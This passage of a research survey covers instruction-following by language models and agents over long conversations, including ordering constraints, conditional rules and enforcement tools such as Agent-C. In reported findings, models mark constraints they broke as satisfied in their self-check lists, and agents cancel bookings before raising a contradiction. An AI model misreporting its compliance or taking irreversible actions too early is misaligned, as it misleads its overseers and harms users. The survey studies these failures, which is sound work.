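| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Never use "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

The headline drop in compliance, from 73% to 20%, was for one prohibition given to Mistral Large 3. The model's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell a lot, but it stayed at 87% or above for the other three prohibitions. Qwen 3.5 omitted the required closing tag more often than not, and Gemma 4 followed every instruction. The clearest declines are therefore in rules that forbid something the model would normally do in a long technical summary, such as using bullet points, rather than in prohibitions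 generally.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that a model's earlier replies act as examples. If every reply begins with "STATUS:", the model has a clear pattern to continue. A reply that obeys a ban on bullet lists has no such visible pattern to copy, and if the model breaks the ban once, it may imitate that list later. *IHDec* (2026) offers some support from another setting. When users repeatedly contradicted the system message about formatting, replies in the user's preferred format weakened the system message's influence on later replies.

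Some of Gamage's figures fit this account. Nemotron followed all three requirements more often at turn 25 than at turn 5, as expected if examples accumulate. Qwen 3.5's results for the closing tag are harder to explain. Gamage writes that this tag leaves no visible trace, but it is text in the reply, just like the incident number. A better explanation consistent with the account is that Qwen omitted the tag so often that it never had a consistent pattern to follow.

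But imitation of earlier replies can't fully explain why models stop following an instruction. In another version of the experiment, Gamage added descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools, about 10,000 tokens of text. At turn 5, when there were few earlier replies to imitate, this lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% in Mistral, from 60% to 10% in Qwen and from 77% to 43% in Nemotron. Gamage takes such results as evidence that the surrounding text draws the model's attention away from the rule. By turn 25, though, Mistral complied 20% of the time with or without the extra text.

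SEQUOR also provides evidence against a strong version of the account. When the user replaced a constraint, models switched to the new one at once, even though up to ten recent replies had followed the old one. A new instruction evidently outweighs those earlier replies. The faster decline in compliance afterwards would make sense if the replies regained some influence as the instruction moved further back in the conversation.

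Gamage proposes separating the explanations by placing a model at a late turn with an invented history in which every earlier reply is flawless. If the model then keeps following the rules, its own past mistakes were probably causing the decline. If compliance still falls, the cause is more likely the amount of text or the age of the rule. COMPLEXIF ran a fairly similar test, using replies from stronger models as the history. Compliance held steady, but the test covered at most ten turns and used different rules.

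All eight rules in Gamage's study concern formatting, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a ban on deleting files. A model could use bullet points in almost every long reply, whereas deletion comes up only at certain points in a task. But after an agent has kept to the ban for 20 turns, the original instruction is still the only evidence of the ban in its history.

### Restating a rule while breaking it

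When a model breaks an earlier rule, it may have lost track of the rule, or it may still be able to state the rule correctly but fail to apply it. Researchers can tell which by copying the conversation at that point and asking the model in the copy to restate the rule. They continue the original conversation with the next request, leaving the question out so that it can't serve as a reminder.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models in conversations of up to 12 turns, each containing one standing constraint. In 70 of 79 failures (88.6%), the model could restate the constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it. The average success rate hardly changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

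Some of the 70 may not be violations, because a reply also counted as a failure if it followed the constraint but didn't properly answer the user's latest question. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall but no more than 96% in any category.

A model can remember an instruction and still fail to follow it. Zhu and Yuan tested six models on numerical constraints at turn 50 of a conversation. The models recalled every constraint but satisfied only 79.2% of them, and all five failures involved counting something within the reply. A model that writes 58 words when the limit is 50 may have miscounted rather than forgotten the limit.

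*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) presents *DriftBench*, a benchmark where miscounting is less of an issue. Each of its 38 research briefs, from 24 scientific fields, gives the model a question, five to eight hard constraints and a few forbidden moves. The model writes a proposal, and over six turns the user then pushes for improvements such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component". In comparison runs, either the model writes only one proposal or the user just types "Continue."

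After each of the first five turns, the models were asked to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation. Their restatements were almost perfect, so they hadn't forgotten the brief. The brief also stayed in the context window, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of that window.

Kruthof's main measure, the knows-but-violates rate, is the share of runs under pressure in which the model restates the brief correctly but violates at least one hard constraint in its final proposal. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the same proposals.

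| Model | Knows-but-violates rate, Opus 4.6 as judge | Knows-but-violates rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Share of individual constraints not satisfied, Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
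| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The judges disagree so much that the absolute rates mean little. GPT-5.4 does best under both, but the worst model depends on the judge. The rates are high partly because one imperfectly followed constraint is enough for a whole run to count toward them. Under the Opus judge, 91.1% of those runs stretched a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. The last column shows that models satisfied most individual constraints.

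Human ratings give a better idea of the effect's size. Across 109 runs, people found an outright violation in 7.7% of single proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The problem is real, but much less common than the highest figures in the table suggest.

The timing also counts against gradual forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from the brief in 42.1% of its proposals at turn 1. That share jumped to 78.9% at turn 2, when the pressure began, and reached 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4 received the same messages, and its share never exceeded 21.1%.

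Flash-Lite may have treated the newest request as more important than the brief. Under OpenAI's rule, a later message supersedes an earlier one from the same source if the two contradict each other, but "make it more novel" doesn't contradict a budget limit. The model should look for novelty within the limit and say so if it can't find any. Kruthof found 282 departures from a constraint in runs of five commercial models, and the model explicitly tried to renegotiate the constraint in only two of them.

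*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open models on puzzles in which a system keeps an explicit record of all commitments so far. Once the models had received feedback on contradictions, 98–100% of their remaining errors were answers that violated the record, even though the record itself was consistent.

### What reminders can and can't fix

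If models break rules because the rules were stated many turns ago, repeating them should solve the problem. The recovery after each replacement in SEQUOR suggests that a recently stated rule has more influence. Gamage accordingly recommends restating prohibitions every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, but derives these intervals from the measured rates of decline and doesn't include a reminder in any of the three versions of the experiment.

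In some DriftBench runs, the model had to go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4 while the user kept up the pressure. This lowered the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as its judge, improved less, from 98.7% to 86.8%. The rate barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and not at all for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models could already restate the brief, so a reminder gave them no new information.

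More specific feedback wasn't reliably better. Kruthof also had GPT-5.4-mini name the constraints each proposal violated. This feedback lowered the rate by 26.3 points for Flash-Lite but made no detectable difference for Sonnet, Llama or Qwen.

Reminders worked better in Zhu and Yuan's simpler conversations, where the user wasn't pressing for something else. Restating the constraint after a failure fully restored compliance in 53.2% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the last two figures are based on 12 and 7 failures. Reminders also have to be up to date. When the user had changed a rule but the automatic reminder still contained the old version, models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases.

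A reminder is therefore easy to add and often useful, but whoever relies on it still has to check the result. Asking the model to repeat the rule doesn't check compliance, since the models in DriftBench could repeat a rule while breaking it. Asking it to assess its own work isn't much more reliable. The final proposals in DriftBench were supposed to include a checklist of constraints, and 229 of the 282 departures concerned a constraint on the model's list. The model marked 223 of these 229 as satisfied and flagged none as a problem.

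## Order: finishing one step before starting the next

An ordering constraint limits when one event may happen relative to another, so a checker needs the trace to test it.

The basic form is "B may not occur before A". A trace satisfies it if every B comes after at least one A. In "do nothing until you have answered", A is the answer and B is any action.

### "Until" in symbols

Linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events, expresses this constraint as

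¬act W answered

The sign ¬ means "not" and W stands for "weak until". The formula holds if no action comes before the first answer. It also holds if the answer never comes and the agent never acts. A stricter formula, ¬act U answered, also requires the answer to come eventually.

The weak version, which doesn't require an answer, fits the user's instruction better because the question already asks for one. An agent that does nothing fails the task without breaking this constraint. A test that scored only the constraint would give that agent full marks, so the task needs a separate score.

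"Answer, then act" is a different instruction, because it requires both events.

| What the agent does | "Do not act until you have answered" | "Answer, then act" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Answers | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Answers, then acts | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Acts, then answers | Violated | Violated |

Suppose a user asks an agent whether it is safe to clear a cache, and the answer is no. Under the instruction "do not act until you have answered", the agent can explain the danger and leave the cache alone. Under "answer, then act", the agent would have to clear the cache anyway.

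The two instructions also differ in when a violation becomes certain. An agent that acts before answering cannot undo the violation later, but software can block the action beforehand. An agent that has answered but not yet acted may still act, so a failure to follow "answer, then act" is certain only when the work ends.

The formula stops restricting anything after the first answer, which is right for "answer before you do anything." But "run the tests before each commit" (a commit saves a version of the code) needs a rule that starts again after each commit, because a single test run on Monday would satisfy the formula for every commit that week. "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" has the same form as the basic rule, with the user's approval in place of the answer.

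### Four traces of "do nothing until you have answered"

Asked what is filling the downloads folder, the agent in the clean-up example might produce any of these traces:

| Trace | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| Answers that old videos fill most of the folder, then moves them | Yes |
| Moves the videos, then gives the same answer | No |
| Writes "Good question, I'll look into it!", moves the videos, then answers | Only if the opening remark counts as an answer |
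| Lists the files and their sizes, answers, then moves the videos | Only if looking doesn't count as acting |

The first two traces leave the folder in the same state and give the user the same information. They differ only in the order of the answer and the action. If the log records a whole turn as one event, the answer and the action share a position and their order is lost. Both traces would then satisfy the formula, because it forbids actions only at positions before the answer. The log therefore has to record each message and each tool call separately.

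The third trace would pass a checker that treats any text as an answer, so "answered" needs a definition, such as a message that gives the information the user asked for. A judge usually has to decide whether a message meets it. The definition should also cover cases where the agent can't get that information. If "I don't have permission to read that folder" doesn't count as an answer, the agent may never act.

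The fourth trace complies if "act" means changing something. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction by sorting an agent's tools into three classes. Lookup tools read information, verify tools check it, and commit tools change the state of the environment. Only a call to a commit tool would then break "do nothing until you have answered".

With real tools, the line between looking something up and taking an action is less clear. The same command line can list files or delete them, opening an email may mark it as read, and searching a paid database costs money. A user with a private folder might also mean "don't look" when they write "do nothing". A reasonable default is to allow any lookup that the answer requires, as long as it changes nothing the user is likely to care about.

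### Chained tasks

Early research on sequential instructions mostly tested whether models could complete a series of steps in which later steps depend on earlier results. In *The SIFo Benchmark*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave models 800 such lists, each with two to six instructions. In one task, the model edits a short text word by word. In another, it answers questions about a passage and revises facts in it. A third splits school maths problems into steps, and the fourth sets security rules, such as requiring a command to include a password that earlier commands may have changed.

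Chaining the steps lets researchers verify the whole list from the last answer alone. If a model misses the password change at step 2, it will accept or reject the wrong command at step 4, and its final answer will be wrong. If the instructions were unconnected, a model could get the last step right after failing the earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of lists with a correct final answer.

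| Model | Text editing | Questions and revisions | Maths | Security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.0 | 43.5 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.0 | 39.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 89.5 | 39.0 |

Every model's accuracy fell from each step to the next, in large part because an error at one step carries over to the rest. GPT-4 scored 42.5% on text editing, where the lists averaged four steps. A model that got each step right about 81% of the time would score about the same (0.81⁴ ≈ 0.43), so the fall doesn't show that models follow a fourth instruction less well than a first.

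Checking only the last step also doesn't establish that a model got every earlier step right. Llama 3 70B gave the right final answer in 18% of the text-editing lists, all of which had at least three steps. If it had got every step right in those lists, it would have averaged at least 0.54 correct steps before its first error across all the lists (0.18 × 3). Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.40, so some of its correct final answers must have followed an intermediate answer that the checker marked wrong.

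The models in this test are now old. The lists also gave the steps in the order they were to be carried out, so a model that worked from top to bottom never had to work out which step came next.

### Steps listed out of order

*RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) separates the order in which questions appear from the order in which the model must answer them. Each prompt contains between 10 and 300 numbered *Jeopardy!* questions, and each question ends by naming the one to answer next. In a linear prompt, that is always the following question. In a jumping prompt, it is a fixed number of questions ahead, wrapping round at the end of the list, so with five questions and a jump of two the order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The model outputs only its answers, in that order. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

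| Model | One question at a time | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |

The paper's headline result is that accuracy dropped "by up to 72%" in jumping prompts. That figure is the drop in percentage points from single questions to jumping prompts. For Qwen3 30B Instruct, which had the largest drop, accuracy had already fallen about 35 points in the linear prompts, where the model only had to work down a long list. The gap between linear and jumping prompts is a fairer measure of the effect of reordering, and it ranges from 13 to 43 points across the six models.

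This gap may overstate how often the models lost track of the order. The scoring matches answers to questions by position, so if a model skips one question, all its later answers are shifted and marked wrong. Between 33% and 60% of the answers marked wrong, depending on the model, were correct answers to a different question in the prompt. In jumping prompts, nearly all the correct answers came within the first 20 or so steps of the route. The system prompt also told the models never to analyse the task, which may have discouraged them from working out the route first.

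In *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, a thesis that extends this work, Reicin (2026) tested prompts that either supplied the route or had the model write it out before answering. These prompts raised coverage, the share of steps that the model attempted, from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. Getting a model to attempt every step is evidently much easier than getting it to put the right answers in the right places. Routes that the model wrote itself worked about 17% better than supplied routes in the same format.

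### A failed step or a wrong order?

A wrong result can come from doing a step badly, leaving it out, or doing it at the wrong time, and the final output often doesn't show which. *CDR-Bench* (2026) addresses this by giving models the same steps in different orders.

Its tasks are recipes for cleaning text. A recipe might remove links and email addresses, then keep the text only if at least 100 words remain. Checking the word count first can change the decision, because the text is longer before the removals. Ordinary software runs each recipe to produce the correct result. A model passes if it matches both the resulting text and the decision to keep or drop it for at least one of three phrasings of the instruction. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could.

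GPT-5.4 passed 30.3% of tasks with a single edit, 22.7% of recipes in which the order of edits didn't matter, and 14.0% of recipes in which it did. Exact editing was therefore hard for the model even when order didn't matter. It solved both orders in only 4.9% of the matched groups. These groups are still informative, because a model that always used the familiar order could solve one version of a recipe but never both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close to that pattern, passing 4.9% of the order-sensitive recipes and no complete group.

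Order seems to have a larger effect for filters, the steps that decide whether to keep a text. GPT-5.4 passed 62.0% of recipes with the filter at the start, 25.0% with it in the middle and 15.0% with it at the end. But recipes that start with a filter are also easier for another reason. If the filter rejects the text, the correct output is the original text, and the model has no editing to do.

When a filter comes late, the model must also apply it to an edited text it hasn't written down yet. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained 19.6 percentage points on filter recipes and much less on recipes with reordered edits. Without reasoning, prompting it to identify the important intermediate versions of the text raised the share of groups in which it succeeded at every filter position from 3.7% to 12.3%. Some apparent problems with order therefore come from difficulty keeping track of intermediate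 results.

*CDR-Bench* looked directly for order errors by examining 1,208 wrong outputs from three models that had been told to swap the usual order of steps. It compared each output with the correct results of the usual and swapped orders. In 59.4% of cases, the output was closer to the result of the usual order. This is consistent with a tendency to fall back on that order, but a badly executed step could also happen to leave the text closer to that result. In 38.6%, the output was closer to the requested result, which looks more like mistakes in carrying out the steps than wrong order. Some models also kept editing after a filter had rejected the text.

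Training scores can also account for dependence between steps. In an example from *LsrIF* (2026), a reply fails to begin with the word "READY" but completes the two later steps. The failure halves the credit for each later step, so the sequence earns 0.33 instead of 0.67.

### An order that the user never stated

Users often leave the order for the agent to work out. Liu and colleagues give the example of a travel agent told to "cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure". The cancellation comes first in the sentence, but a sensible agent checks that the next departure has a window seat before it cancels anything. The unstated rule is ¬cancel W replacement_found. An agent that follows the order of the words can leave the user without a flight.

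This happened in their experiments. Seven of the 17 models tested cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In the first version of each task, the agent should do what the user asks. In the second, the researchers changed one detail of the request, the data or the tools so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, information may be missing, constraints may contradict each other or a tool may fail during the work. When the task would change something, the agent passes the second version only if it makes no critical commit call and a judge, GPT-5.4, finds that it explicitly refused or asked. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero on pairs.

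Gemini 3.1 Pro got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%; the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should not. With contradictory constraints, as in the flight example, the figures were 90% and 41%. The judge found refusals about as often in responses to tasks that would change something (63.0%) as in responses to tasks that only asked for information (62.0%).

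These rates measure more than whether an agent gets steps in order, because an agent that never notices a contradiction fails just like one that notices too late. The most direct evidence about timing comes from runs in which the agent took the critical action and then told the user it was holding back. This happened in 2.6% of all runs in which the agent should have held back. On tasks that would change something, it happened in 10.1% of such runs for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Failing to hold back at all was far more common, at 19.7%.

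Checking first doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool result had already shown it. A useful ordering rule therefore has to specify what the check must find, as well as when the agent must make it.

### Enforcing order in software

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, software that can enforce both parts of such a rule. In one example, a shop's assistant must identify a customer before it opens an order. The developer writes a "Before" rule that requires the assistant to call find_user_id_by_email before get_order_details. The rule also requires that the first call found a user and that this user owns the order.

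Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about every moment in a trace. Leaving out the extra requirements, the translation is

∀t (B at t → ∃t′ < t (A at t′))

Under the basic ordering constraint, the agent may call B only if it has already called A, and it doesn't have to call B at all. A separate "Seq" rule requires both calls, with A before B. Seq alone would accept a trace in which the agent acts, answers and acts again, because that trace contains an answer followed by an action. A full version of "answer, then act" needs both rules.

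When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and runs a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs. With an open model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the call and generate another. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities needed for this, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again instead. If the attempts run out, Agent-C records an error that the model can read at the next step.

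Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers. Some rules covered things other than order, such as where a refund may go. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and setting | Followed every rule | Followed every rule and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
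| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The perfect scores are by design, since Agent-C blocks any call that would break the rules. The last column is more informative, because strict enforcement could have left agents stuck but didn't lower any model's success rate. Some of the gain may come from tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed by breaking a rule, which this measure counts as failures. The protection matters more when customers try to get around the rules. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every rule only 23.5% of the time without Agent-C. Agent-C also slows agents down, raising Qwen3 32B's average time on ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

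Agent-C can enforce only rules written in its language, which can't express that one call must come immediately after another. A bigger limitation for "do nothing until you have answered" is that Agent-C's trace records tool calls, while an answer is ordinary text. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem with rules that require a customer's confirmation, so they added a tool, action_confirmed, that only records the approval in the trace. A similar tool could record that the agent has answered. But if the model decides when to call it, the guarantee depends on the model's judgement, and the model could again count "Good question, I'll look into it!" as an answer.

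A language model can do some of the translation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into rules, Qwen3 8B scored the same as it did with the handwritten rules, with full compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed. But that policy was a finished document for a known set of tools. A user who types "do nothing until you have answered" halfway through a job hasn't said which tools count as doing something, so the translator would have to decide whether listing a folder is allowed. Agent-C would strictly enforce the resulting rule even if that decision was wrong.

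## Condition: rules that apply only in some cases

A conditional instruction has a test, an action to take if the test is true, and a default if it is false. In "if the backup fails, email me", the test is whether the backup failed and the action is to send an email. The user doesn't state the default, but presumably it is to send nothing.

### "If", "only if" and "in the summary only"

"If the backup fails, email me" and "email me only if the backup fails" are different rules. In symbols, they are

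backup fails → email

email → backup fails

| What happens | "If it fails, email me" | "Email me only if it fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Backup fails, agent emails | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Backup fails, agent sends nothing | Violated | Satisfied |
| Backup succeeds, agent emails | Satisfied | Violated |
| Backup succeeds, agent sends nothing | Satisfied | Satisfied |

People often say "email me if the backup fails" or "email me only if the backup fails" when they mean both. An agent that emails after every successful backup obeys the wording of the first instruction but will annoy the person who gave it. Neither instruction requires a backup, so an agent that never runs one satisfies both. The agent also has to decide what counts as a failure, for instance when the backup finishes but skips two locked files.

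The word "if" can introduce a one-off condition or a standing one. An agent needs to check a one-off condition only once, so it is done with "if the folder is over 10 GB, compress it" after it has looked at the size and acted on it. A standing condition needs a check every time the situation comes up. For example, "whenever a backup fails, email me" still applies to the fortieth backup.

Some conditions depend on what has happened so far, and others on which part of the work the rule covers. Whether "if the test fails" holds depends on an event in the trace, so the agent must run the test before it can decide. "No jargon, in the summary only" applies to only some sentences of a reply, so a checker has to find the summary before it can check the rule. Similarly, "Only touch files older than a year", from the folder clean-up, applies to only some files.

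When a rule doesn't specify which cases it covers, the model has to decide. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes programming rules like this, including one about invalid input. In five runs with the same rules, models split three to two over whether a particular input counted as invalid. In another case, the models applied the invalid-input rule where a different rule should have applied, and their code raised an error instead of returning 29.75. Removing the invalid-input rule restored the right answer.

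### Missed triggers and false triggers

A model can break a conditional rule by not acting when the condition holds (a missed trigger) or by acting when it doesn't (a false trigger). It can easily avoid either error by making the other. For example, a model that always acts never misses a trigger, but it acts wrongly whenever the condition doesn't hold.

Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before moving any file larger than 1 GB and to move the rest without asking. Of 100 files, 20 are larger than 1 GB.

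| Agent | Large files it asks about | Small files it asks about | Score on large files | Score on all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20% |
| Checks the size | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 90% | 94% |
| Never asks | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 80% |

A benchmark that scores only the large files ranks the agent that always asks first, even though that agent ignores the condition. Scoring all the files reveals this failure, but gives a decent score to the agent that never asks, because most files are small. Balanced accuracy, the average of an agent's accuracy on large files and its accuracy on small files, is 50% for both of these agents and 92.5% for the agent that checks the size.

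*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors in conversations where the model should speak up at the right moment. In one example, a user who has put a cello in a taxi's trunk later writes "I've arrived", and the model should mention the cello. In control versions, an intervening message has already resolved the problem, so the model should give no reminder.

| Model | Gave a needed reminder | Gave no needless reminder |
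|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 92.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 82.7% |

GPT-5.2 almost never missed a reminder but gave needless ones in more than half of the controls. Its unweighted average across the two columns is 71.1%, slightly below the much older GPT-4o's 72.8%. The comparison is rough because the controls cover only three of the five scenario types. A needless reminder about a cello does little harm, but an agent that wrongly concludes that a condition for deletion has been met could destroy files.

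False triggers also occur when the rule is explicit. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in classification tasks, such as treating a case as urgent if the medical note mentions the code word "saffron". Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules 85–96% of the time. They mostly ignored near-synonyms and decoy words, as they should. But when a note contained a longer word built on the code word, such as "velvetwood" for "velvet", they got only 28–31% of cases right. The rule applied if the code word appeared "anywhere", so some of these errors may come from reading the rule too literally.

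An exception is a condition that switches a rule off. If a user writes "delete the duplicates unless they're in the Work folder", a model that misses the exception deletes the duplicates in that folder too. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested 11 models, mostly with reasoning switched off, and found that they scored consistently low when an exception determined whether a rule applied. *ContextAdapt* (2026) reports much lower error rates for documented exceptions to professional rules. Models followed the default rule in 3.5% of relevant responses when an exception applied, and invoked an exception whose conditions weren't met in 1.3%.

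### Conditional scores in agent benchmarks

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. It scores a conditional constraint only if its condition holds. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and also left out rules that didn't apply. Both benchmarks therefore miss false triggers, where a model follows a rule whose condition isn't met. The table adds a result from *ScopeIF* (2026), which compares constraints on a whole reply with conditional ones.

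| Source | Model | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% |
| *ScopeIF* | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 46.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | 12 models pooled | 76.0% | 79.7% |

To find out why conditional constraints were harder, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four models had failed, deleted the condition, and told the model to follow the rule outright. The model then succeeded in over 30% of cases, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition applied. In the other cases, it failed even without the condition. Such misjudgments could explain most of the gap between conditional and plain constraints. If 30% of o1-mini's conditional failures disappeared, its score would rise from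 37.5% to about 56% (37.5 + 0.3 × 62.5), close to its 59.8% on plain constraints.

The newer models in Harness-IF show no such gap. They did 3.7 points better on conditional rules than on plain commands, but this difference deserves little weight. A GPT-5.2 judge took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues tried another judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62.1% of the time. The benchmarks also share no models and use different rules, so it is unclear whether models have improved or the conditions in coding tasks are easier to judge.

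Default behaviour can inflate scores on triggered cases as well. Under a rule such as "validate the configuration whenever it changes", an agent that always validates gets full marks without checking for changes. Huang and colleagues reran tasks with a rule withheld to see what models did unprompted, and used the results to label many of their rules. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points below their overall accuracy on rules that went against the default behaviour.

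Recent models still struggle to find the applicable rules in long documents. In *RuleTrek* (2026), which covers six domains, GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest of 11 models at identifying these rules and their dependencies, with 62.5%. Even when the researchers supplied the correct rules, it scored only 60.4% at applying them.

### Inside a model that follows a conditional rule

A model could fail a conditional rule by getting the test wrong, or by getting it right and then choosing the wrong action. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked for the test and the choice of action inside three small open models. Their basic prompt gives the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples, and a new number.

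A model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The researchers ran the model on a base prompt and on a second prompt, called the donor. They copied the donor's last-token activation from one layer into the same place in the base run and let that run continue. If the answer changed, the copied activation carried information that affected it. By repeating this at every layer, they found where that information appeared.

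| Prompt | Rule | Is the number above 5? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Dog if above 5, otherwise cat | Yes | Dog |
| New number | Dog if above 5, otherwise cat | No | Cat |
| Swapped rule | Cat if above 5, otherwise dog | Yes | Cat |
| Swapped rule, new number | Cat if above 5, otherwise dog | No | Dog |

The prompts with the swapped rule distinguish a layer that holds only the result of the test from one that already holds the answer. If the layer holds only the test result, copying from the "swapped rule" prompt replaces one "yes" with another, and the base run still outputs "dog". If it already holds the chosen word, copying replaces "dog" with "cat" and the answer changes. Copying from the last prompt has the opposite effects, because that prompt has a different test result from the base prompt but the same answer.

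In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, layers 20 to 22 carried the result of the test. Copying from the "swapped rule" prompt at those layers never changed the answer, while copying from the "swapped rule, new number" prompt changed it 97–100% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, with rates of 99% for the "swapped rule" prompt and 0% for the other. The model therefore computed whether the number was above 5 before it selected a word. An earlier trace of the test appeared at the number itself, around layers 14 and 15.

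The test stage also appeared in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and with the rule written in six languages. It met a preset criterion in 17 of the 18 model-language combinations. Other tests, such as whether a word begins with a vowel, gave similar results.

Thavarasa and Sukumar found no equally general stage for selecting the answer. They trained a small adjustment to the later activations that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" every time, but it worked at most 1.3% of the time for "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, it also worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it was tied to particular answer words. They tried only a limited range of methods, so a more complicated mechanism for selecting answers might still exist.

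The experiment's most realistic variations replaced the animals with "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", or used longer answers. The test stage also appeared in Gemma-3-4B. An agent told to act "if the tests fail" has a harder job, because the test result may be thousands of tokens back and the action may take several tool calls. The models in the experiment also got at least 92% of the prompts right, so the results show more about how a model follows a simple rule than about why an agent fails to follow a complicated one. If larger models work the same way, developers might be able to read the result of the model's test of the condition from its activations before the agent acts on it.

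### Conditions that nobody stated

Some conditions are so obvious that people leave them out. Asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most frontier models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied such unstated prerequisites and asked whether models lack the knowledge or fail to use it. They define the proper use of a constraint by four requirements:

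1. Knowledge: a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can tell whether the constraint applies with over 80% accuracy.
2. Symmetry: the probe does about equally well whether the constraint is present or absent, with a gap of at most 5 points.
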